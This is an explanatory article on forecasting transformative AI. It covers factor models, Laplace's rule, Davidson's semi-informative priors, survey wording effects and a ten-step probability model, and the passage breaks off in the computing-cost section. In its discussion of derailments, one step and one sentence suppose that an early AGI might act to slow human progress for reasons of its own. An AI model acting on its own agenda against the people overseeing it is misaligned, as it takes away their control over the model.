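# Forecasting transformative AI from little data: factor models, order-of-magnitude bounds and their limits

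## The event to be forecast and why the evidence is thin

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. No AI has had such an effect yet, so forecasters usually predict when TAI will arrive by splitting the question into parts they can estimate and combining the results. Many forecast a related target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at human level.

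Forecasts of transformative AI differ widely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten necessary steps and arrives at a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI", meaning AGI that is also cheap and widely used, by 2043. In the same year Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model based on growth in the computation available for training AI. The analyst John Crox reran it with newer data in 2025 and got a date of 2030 for AGI, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on such forecasts, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. A central date of 2030 implies a probability of more than one half by 2043, over a hundred times the first estimate. Ignorance of the field does not explain the gap, since Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI when he wrote the paper and had won the top prize in a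 technology-forecasting tournament. Part of the gap arises because the models forecast different events, and much of the rest comes from their different methods.

### Why there is no frequency to count

Most probabilities people rely on are frequencies. An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of insured houses, and the estimate improves as records accumulate. Transformative AI has no past cases to count. Waiting for more records will not help, because a first arrival can happen only once, and the forecast is no longer needed after it happens.

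Forecasters also get no practice at predicting transformative AI. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and over hundreds of days can check whether rain followed about 70% of such forecasts. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to test calibration against. Even people who know a great deal about AI systems therefore have no track record in predicting this event.

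The remaining evidence is indirect. One piece is that researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s without producing TAI. This counts against the idea that TAI is easy to build, but it is harder to say how strongly.

Trends in the inputs to AI are much better documented. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one step of arithmetic. Forecasters can plot training compute, spending on chips and the efficiency of algorithms over many years. But to get a date from these trends, they must also know how much input transformative AI requires, and there is no record of that.

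Forecasters use analogies to make up for the missing data, with mixed success. They may guess how much computation AGI requires from how much a human brain performs. To estimate the delay between invention and economic effect, they usually look to electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, since people can use software without rewiring factories. A forecaster who compares AI to the electric motor will get a later date than one who compares it to a web application, and the data on AI so far do not show which comparison is better.

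The last kind of evidence is judgment, gathered through surveys and forecasting platforms. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A shift of 37 years in six years suggests both that users learned a great deal and that the 2020 forecast rested on little evidence. Deliberation does not reliably produce agreement. In a tournament on existential risks, domain experts and forecasters with excellent short-term records still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

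### Factor models

A factor model estimates a quantity by estimating its parts separately and combining them, usually by multiplying. A familiar example is the Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for reaching rough answers this way. Suppose someone asks how many hairdressers a town of 100,000 people can support. Few people know, but most can guess the parts. If each inhabitant has six haircuts a year, the town needs 600,000 haircuts. A hairdresser who does ten a day on 230 days a year does 2,300, so the town can support about 260 hairdressers. If people go only four times a year, the answer falls to about 174, because an error in one factor throws the result off by the same proportion. Anyone who doubts the estimate can check it by counting the town's hairdressers.

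The Drake equation applies the same method to something that nobody can go and count, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that humans could detect. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give it in its classic form, with seven factors:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ is the fraction of stars with planets, and $n_e$ is the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets. $f_l$ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises; $f_i$ is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence; and $f_c$ is the fraction of intelligent civilisations that others could detect. $L$ is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts on average. The product of the first six factors is the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying this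 rate by $L$ gives the number that exist at any one time. For example, if one appears every ten years and each lasts 1,000 years, about 100 exist together.

Astronomers can measure the rate of star formation, but they have only one known case, the Earth, from which to estimate the fraction of planets on which life arises. That case is weak evidence because observers would find life on their own planet however rare it is elsewhere. The Drake equation multiplies the two factors together, so its result can be no more certain than its least certain factor. The astronomer Jill Tarter, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, called the equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", which also fairly describes factor models of TAI.

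Factor models come in two main forms. In a step model, the factors are events that must all happen, and the output is the probability that they do. If three steps have chances of 80%, 70% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. Adding a fourth step at 90% lowers it to about 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built a step model, with steps for software, hardware, and avoiding wars, regulation and other derailments.

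A threshold model forecasts the date when a growing quantity will reach an estimated requirement. For illustration, suppose that AGI needs 10²⁹ FLOP and that the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Reaching the requirement takes six tenfold increases, so the model gives 2032. A requirement ten times larger would delay that date by only two years. Davidson's model is a threshold model, as is its predecessor, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy.

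The form of a model pushes its forecast in one direction. Adding a step to a step model can lower the probability but never raise it. In a threshold model with steady growth, the requirement is always met eventually, however large it is, so only the date is uncertain. A war that halts chip production has an obvious place in a step model, but a threshold model includes it only if the forecaster remembers to let the growth rate fall.

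### The terms that the forecasts use

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance that both A and B happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. The condition can change the probability a great deal. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a very fast build-up of chip factories and power plants is much more likely if the world is on its way to transformative AGI than it is overall, because the chips would have a valuable use.

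An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Published estimates of $N$ in the Drake equation range from 0.0003 to 100 million, or about eleven orders of magnitude. Estimates this far apart are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. The midpoint between 1 and 10,000 is 100 on that scale and about 5,000 on an ordinary one. Growth by a constant percentage also appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it convenient for threshold models.

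A point estimate is a single number for an uncertain quantity, and a distribution spreads probability over the values it might take. "AGI in 2047" is a point estimate. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which are two points on a distribution. Reporting only the 2047 date leaves out the 10% chance that this happens by 2027.

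The median is the value with half the probability on either side, while the mean is the average, which a few enormous values can raise greatly. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined published guesses for the Drake factors at random, the median number of civilisations was 100 and the mean was 53 million. Forecasts of TAI nearly always state medians, partly because anyone who allows some chance that TAI never arrives has no finite mean date to report.

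### Which event the date refers to

The forecaster has to define the event before doing any of this arithmetic. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people use it in ordinary products and work. Finally, its effects on productivity, employment or security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

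Transformative AI (TAI) is, strictly, defined by its measurable effects. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some later forecasters made this testable by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, others by requiring the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. These tests differ, so each forecast has to state which one it uses.

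The test behind the 0.4% is very demanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale by 2043, at under 25 dollars for the equivalent of an hour of human work, and with capable, affordable robot bodies, since many valuable tasks are physical. Self-driving vehicles safer than human drivers would not meet the test on their own, and neither would a superhuman AGI that costs too much to run. The strict definition explains a good part of the low figure but not all of it, because the contest's judges started from the same wording and put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

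Survey forecasts can depend heavily on wording, even when the events described should coincide. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected the views of 2,778 researchers on future AI, including two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation. Yet Sarma and colleagues report median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

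Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the 69-year gap, because the survey asked when occupations *could* be automated, whether or not employers had done it. Some delay would be natural under the description of full automation given by Sarma and colleagues, which requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted their text and the researchers then checked it. A more likely explanation for the gap is that people picture something different when they hear "every occupation" than when they hear "every task". The meaning of HLMI also varies between surveys. An older one, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used it for machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

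The gap remains in the newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts surveyed the researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The table compares the medians from this round with those from the two earlier rounds. The new medians are as reported in a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier ones are from Sarma and colleagues.

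| Year of questioning | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Both dates have moved closer to the present, and the gap between them has nearly halved in two rounds. According to Portfolio, which gives 2059 rather than the table's 2060, the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and question wording contribute. Only about 10% of the researchers they invited replied. The authors also suspect that the sample underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were already 21 months old on publication, a long time in this field.

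The medians also depend on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then chooses how to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and how to pool the curves. A date as remote as 2116 may therefore reflect the shape of the chosen curve as well as what the researchers believe.

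Other forecasters forecast a less demanding event. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This covers one occupation, requires no robots, and could happen inside a single firm years before most other workers notice anything. Under a loose enough definition, the event may already have happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That definition sets no limit on cost and doesn't require physical work or wide use, and 23 respondents (22.3%) said that AGI already exists.

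## What can be inferred from its not having happened yet

Researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field. By most definitions they have not succeeded. The simplest use of this fact is to estimate how high the yearly chance of success could have been before decades of failure became unlikely.

Suppose that AGI has the same chance $p$ of arriving each year. The chance of $n$ years in a row without it is then $(1-p)^n$. A forecaster can reject any value of $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely, which is the usual cut-off. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

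Seventy years without AGI are therefore compatible with a chance as high as about 4.2% a year, which compounds to 35% over the ten years to 2036. The calculation sets no lower limit, so the record is also compatible with no chance at all.

### The much longer record of human survival

The same kind of calculation is far more informative about natural extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to put an upper bound on the chance that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes will wipe out humanity. The method covers causes nobody has thought of, because it relies only on how long the species has lasted.

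*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, so the $3/n$ rule puts the yearly chance of extinction below about 1 in 67,000, or 0.15% a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use two other cut-offs. A yearly chance above 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of lasting this long, and a yearly chance above 1 in 14,000 would have given it less than one in a million. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which lowers the limit at the 10% cut-off to 1 in 870,000. At the one-in-a-million cut-off, the seventy-year record of AI research would exclude only yearly chances of transformative AI above about 18%.

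The extinction record is more useful than the record of AI research because it is much longer than the period being forecast. A century is one two-thousandth of humanity's 200,000 years, while a decade is a seventh of the time researchers have spent on AI.

Only survivors can study a survival record, so the record might be long even if extinction were common. This observer selection effect also applies to the single case of life on Earth in the Drake equation. To measure it, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second random event to their model, in which early humans become able to study their own history. In the simplest version, this event has a constant rate. However low they set that rate, the one-in-a-million limit rose by a factor of only about 1.2, and the 10% limit by a factor of less than two. The limits rose so little because, if extinction were common, most of the lineages that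 ever produced scientists would have done so early, and those scientists would find a short record.

The limit does not hold if scientists can appear only after a nearly fixed time. If every lineage needed 195,000 years to produce them, only the last 5,000 years of survival would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia. Independent records also fit their limit. The fossils of a typical human-like species span about 620,000 years, and mass extinctions have come about once every 30 million years.

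Their limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases. This condition is a serious problem for the AGI calculation, because spending, computation and the number of researchers have all grown enormously since 1956, and the chance of success next year may be well above the average for the past seventy years. A forecaster who believes this cannot treat even 35% as an upper limit.

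### Laplace's rule of succession

To get a probability instead of a limit, a forecaster has to say how plausible each value of $p$ was before the record began. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He initially treated all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.

Applied to AGI, each year without success makes high values of $p$ less plausible. After $n$ failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, the chance it gave of that run. Multiplying by $n+1$ makes the total equal 1, and the chance of success on the next trial is the average value of $p$:

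$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The result equals the frequency of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The imaginary success keeps the estimate above zero.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), published two years before his compute-based model, applied this rule to AGI before proposing a better one. It defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The years from 1956 to 2020 count as 64 failures, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 65/66 chance of failure. After another failure, the chance of failure in the following year is 66/67, and so on. Multiplying the sixteen fractions for 2021 to 2036 cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves a 65/81 chance of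 no AGI by 2036. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is too optimistic in giving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, because its forecasts from 1956 are implausible. With no failures on record, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly. It also gives a chance of over 98% by 2020. The early figures depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, since using monthly instead of yearly trials raises the ten-year chance to 99%. For forecasts made in 2020 the unit hardly matters, and monthly trials also give about 20% by 2036.

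The same defect affects the popular rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because people already know that most buildings last much longer.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's alternative keeps the series of trials with an unknown constant chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes generalises Laplace's single imaginary success and controls how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. The trial definition sets what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research effort.

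Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. A prior is an opinion held before considering certain evidence, here the achievements of AI research. Davidson calls his priors semi-informative because he bases them on general knowledge about how technology develops but not on how AI systems work.

If the first-trial probability is $1/X$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(X + n/v)$. Suppose that $X$ is 100 and fifty trials fail. The chance falls from 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers the fall to 1/150 the most reasonable. Fifty failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1% chance on each trial, but they should lower the estimate somewhat. He recommends setting $v$ between 0.5 and 1.

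With one virtual success the fractions cancel as they did for Laplace. The chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials, after $n$ failures, is

$$\frac{m}{X - 1 + n + m}$$

When $n$ is zero, the probability of AGI reaches 50% at $m = X-1$. Someone who chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 would therefore have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255.

The table applies the formula to four first-trial probabilities, counting each calendar year as a trial, starting in 1956. Its second column shows the chance for a sixteen-year period with no earlier failures.

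| First-trial probability | First 16 years of research | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures | 2027 to 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

For a forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance of success over the next sixteen years from 5.1% to 4.2%. At 1/1000 the effect is smaller. The failures greatly change the forecast only for someone who began extremely optimistic. With these choices, after 64 years of failure, no first-trial probability can give more than a 16/80, or 20%, chance of success by 2036.

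Davidson concludes that the long history of failure to build AGI cannot justify a very low forecast. Anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 on this evidence must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Changing the start-time makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start to 2000 raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. That is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. A sceptic might start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. This gives 0.22% if every year counts equally. Davidson instead weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, and found that the seven millennia before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years. This weighting raises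 the estimate to about 3%.

### Choosing the first-trial probability from reference classes

The record provides so little evidence that the forecast depends mainly on the first-trial probability. To choose this probability, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are groups of comparable cases whose frequency of success might apply to AGI.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failed projects this list omits, he assumes a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimist who expected a 50% chance of success within fifty years would choose about 1/50. Davidson finds it hard to defend anything below 1/3000, which would mean about a 3% chance of success within a century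 of sustained work.

Two other classes suggest upper limits. The first is the many transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build at once. If each had a high chance of success, the world would see far more revolutions than it does, which suggests a chance below 1/100. The second is the technologies that have already transformed work and society, of which there are very few. Davidson gets a limit of 1/130 by assuming that there have been two and that the chance of one arriving rises with the pace of technological progress.

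The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least informative because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all the arguments for it fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. His reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would suggest a much lower value. The reference classes play a similar role to the fossil record in the extinction study, but the fossil record contains many species with known lifespans, while AGI has no such close analogues.

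Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, mistakenly gives the preferred first-trial probability as 4%. The preferred value is 1/300, which produces a roughly 4% chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would produce a chance of about 15% by that date.

### Counting research effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years of work on AI and as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires, and because an extra thousand researcher-years matters much more in a small field than in a large one.

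For researcher-years, he assumed that the calendar-year estimate would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. He put AI research's growth at about 11% a year, which produces roughly two and a half times as many trials each year. In the formula, the 64 years up to 2020 then count as about 160 trials, and the 16 years up to 2036 count as about 40. With $X$ at 300, the chance is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The estimate roughly doubles instead of rising two and a half times, because faster growth also increases the number of past failures.

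The compute version requires a forecast of future training runs. Davidson assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that spending on the largest run would rise from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to either $100 million or $100 billion. The largest run would then use about 2,000 or 2 million times as much computation as GPT-3's. He also assumed that five doublings of computation were equivalent to one doubling of cumulative research. The resulting probability was 7% for the lower spending figure and 13% for the higher. He then averaged in other methods, some based on estimates of the brain's computation, and reached a central compute estimate of 15%.

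The next table gives Davidson's results for AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns use first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 for a calendar year, and the high column also assumes fast growth in research and computation.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
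| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The compute row is not directly comparable with the other two, because its central and high figures already give half their weight to a late start. A late start raises the estimate because it discards most of the failures.

Davidson estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, using a weighted combination of the three definitions and giving some weight to AGI being impossible. Less and more favourable inputs gave him a range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is only 20%. The high figures in the table come mostly from forecasts that research and computation will keep growing quickly. Those forecasts are a different kind of evidence from the fact that AGI has not happened yet.

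### Updating the estimate to the end of 2026

Another six years without AGI bring the number of failures to 70 and leave ten years until 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar-year trials, the formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer years left, because the chance of AGI in the next year has dropped only from 1/364 to 1/370.

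It is still odd that the formula's probability has dropped at all. AI systems improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, and forecasters on Metaculus brought their median date for AGI forward by decades. The formula doesn't take such progress into account, so a year of major advances counts as a failure just as much as a year in which nothing happened.

Davidson deliberately left this evidence out. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and all they had learned since was the yearly inputs to AI research and that AGI did not yet exist. He lists the omission as a weakness and notes that it makes his near-term forecasts too high if current systems are plainly far from AGI. For readers who thought in 2021 that AGI could be ruled out for a few years, he recalculated his central estimate on the assumption that it would not arrive by 2025. This lowered the chance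 of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

That assumption has since come true under most definitions, so his method now implies a figure closer to 4.6% than to 8%. That figure remains a starting point for someone who has not looked at the technology. A forecaster impressed by recent systems should arrive at a higher figure, but the framework cannot show how much higher.

### Objections to the framework

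Joe Halpern, a computer scientist and one of three academics who reviewed Davidson's work, objected to expressing this kind of uncertainty with a single probability measure, which is one definite set of probabilities for all possible outcomes. A single measure can give the same 50% chance of heads to a coin known to be fair and to a coin nobody knows anything about, although a sensible person might bet differently on them. Halpern would keep a set of probability measures, each weighted by how much confidence it deserves. He also suspected that ten clever people would think of important factors that the framework omits, such as a government hostile to AI research.

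Davidson, who links to the reviews in an appendix, replied that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and agreed that it probably leaves out unknown factors. Merging the measures into one is harmless for someone who chooses the action with the best average result, but not for someone more cautious. In his example, preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally credible measures imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near. Preparing is worth only 0.6 on average, so the first person does not prepare. The cautious person does, because they want to limit how much worse off they could be than if they had made the other choice, and that is at most 1 if they prepare and 2 if they don't.

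Other critics reject treating AGI development as a series of trials. Commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader argued that AGI has no clear first trial, and that whichever trial someone picks as the first is no guide to the chances of later ones. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, because they lacked the materials and theory, but by the late nineteenth century success was close to inevitable. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials, each with a similar chance of working. The first reader answered that Edison's search was a short final stage, nearly a century after the first experiments with incandescent light.

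The critic is right that a constant chance is a poor description of how inventions happen. Davidson agrees but denies that this matters much to his results. His formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI might require, and a forecaster can judge whether that distribution is reasonable without believing that research is really a series of trials. He also tested models in which AGI requires several achievements, either in any order or one after another. In these models the chance of success is almost zero at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines.

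To compare them fairly, he gave each model the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years. After about fifty years, the yearly chances in the sequential models were within a factor of two of those in the simple one. When the simple model's first-trial probability was 1/300, requiring two achievements in any order raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The estimates rise because these models move probability from the early decades to later ones.

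They also assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing, so there might be only one. If a forecaster knows that several are missing, the estimate falls sharply. Davidson shows this by applying Laplace's rule to each missing achievement separately and treating them as independent. One missing achievement gives the familiar 20% chance by 2036, two give 4%, and three give 0.8%.

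## Breaking the event into steps and multiplying their probabilities

Unlike Davidson's missing achievements, which were interchangeable and independent, the events in a step model are specific and can influence one another. Examples are cheaper computation and the absence of a major war.

### The chain rule as a procedure

The chain rule extends the multiplication for two events to any number of them. For three events it is

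$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another.

A forecaster lists steps that are each necessary for the event and together sufficient for it. They put the steps in order, estimate the probability of each one assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities.

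Assuming that the steps are independent can change the answer several-fold. Suppose that cheap AGI has a 16% chance of arriving by some date, and that a massive expansion of chip production has a 10% chance overall but a 46% chance if cheap AGI is on its way. The chance of both is 0.16 × 0.46, or 7.4%. A forecaster who multiplies by the overall 10% instead gets 1.6%.

The order of the steps makes no difference in principle, because P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B), but some orders are easier to think about. Most people would find it easier to judge how many chip factories the world would build if it had AGI than to judge the chance of AGI from the number of factories.

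### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply this procedure to transformative AGI by 2043, including its price limit of $25 an hour. That limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less. The last column of the table shows the running product of the probabilities.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
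| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI systems do not themselves cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
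| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

For the algorithms, the authors look at supposedly easier problems that researchers had not solved by 2023. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them, but after a decade of work nobody could make a simulated worm crawl or eat. They also collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, going back to 1940, and 27 had already proved too optimistic. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists; six years later there was a worldwide shortage of them. The authors conclude that current algorithms lack something fundamental. They still give this step a 60% probability, because researchers had made several major advances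 within a decade of starting to train AI on graphics chips, and had twenty more years to make others.

The learning step requires AGIs to learn skilled work faster than people do. People need twenty to thirty years of practice, much of it sequential, since each attempt depends on the result of the last. An AI chef that improves its technique after every soufflé cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a human can. If AGI had to learn every job this way, the paper estimates, the algorithms and hardware might exist by 2043, but AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073. Developers could avoid the delay by training AGIs in realistic simulations, on huge recordings of people at work, or through many copies that pool their experience. The paper puts the chance that these methods work well enough and soon enough at 40%.

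The authors give the robot step a 60% probability. If a robot lasts 20,000 working hours and its body may account for $10 of the hourly $25, the body can cost up to $200,000. The authors guess that Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, would have sold for about that much, and Tesla was aiming for $20,000 with its own. They worry more about building enough robots, because doing a tenth of the world's work might require 40 million new ones a year. Tesla took 13 years to go from its first car to producing a million cars a year.

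The step on chips and electricity shows how conditional probabilities work. The paper considers seven equally likely levels of need, ranging from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to over a billion. For comparison, the world made about two million wafers with the most advanced technology in 2022. The paper estimates that industry would almost certainly meet the lowest needs and almost certainly fail to meet the highest. Averaged over the seven levels, the chance of making enough wafers is 51%, and the chance of building enough power plants is 57%. Multiplying these averages would give 29%, but the paper's estimate is 46% because an AGI that needs few chips also needs little electricity, so the two parts tend to succeed or fail together.

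The other five steps are possible derailments. An event that happens once a century on average has an 18% chance of happening within twenty years. The paper also predicts that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive in the last few years before then, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. The paper assumes that a depression happens once every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one in twenty years, and that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. That leaves a 95% chance of avoiding this derailment.

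They consider war more dangerous, and put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% if the world is on course for transformative AGI. One reason is that China might invade Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. Another is that a country whose rival is about to build AGI has a motive to attack. Regulation also becomes more likely as people see machines that can replace them. Better technology makes natural pandemics less likely but engineered ones more likely. An early AGI that is highly intelligent but expensive might also advise humans to slow down, or try to slow them down for reasons of its own.

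### Inside the 16% step

The lowest probability in the model comes from a smaller model of computing costs. It starts with an estimate that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP per second. Cotra's Biological Anchors report had used 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, based on about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons that each fire about once a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add three orders of magnitude because an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron. They add two more because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, is computing even when it does not fire.

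In 2023 the best AI chip, Nvidia's H100, could perform about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, and the paper assumes it rents for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain would take 100,000 to a million of these chips, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the cost must fall by four to five orders of magnitude. The paper requires at least five, because the $25 also has to cover training and the robot's body.

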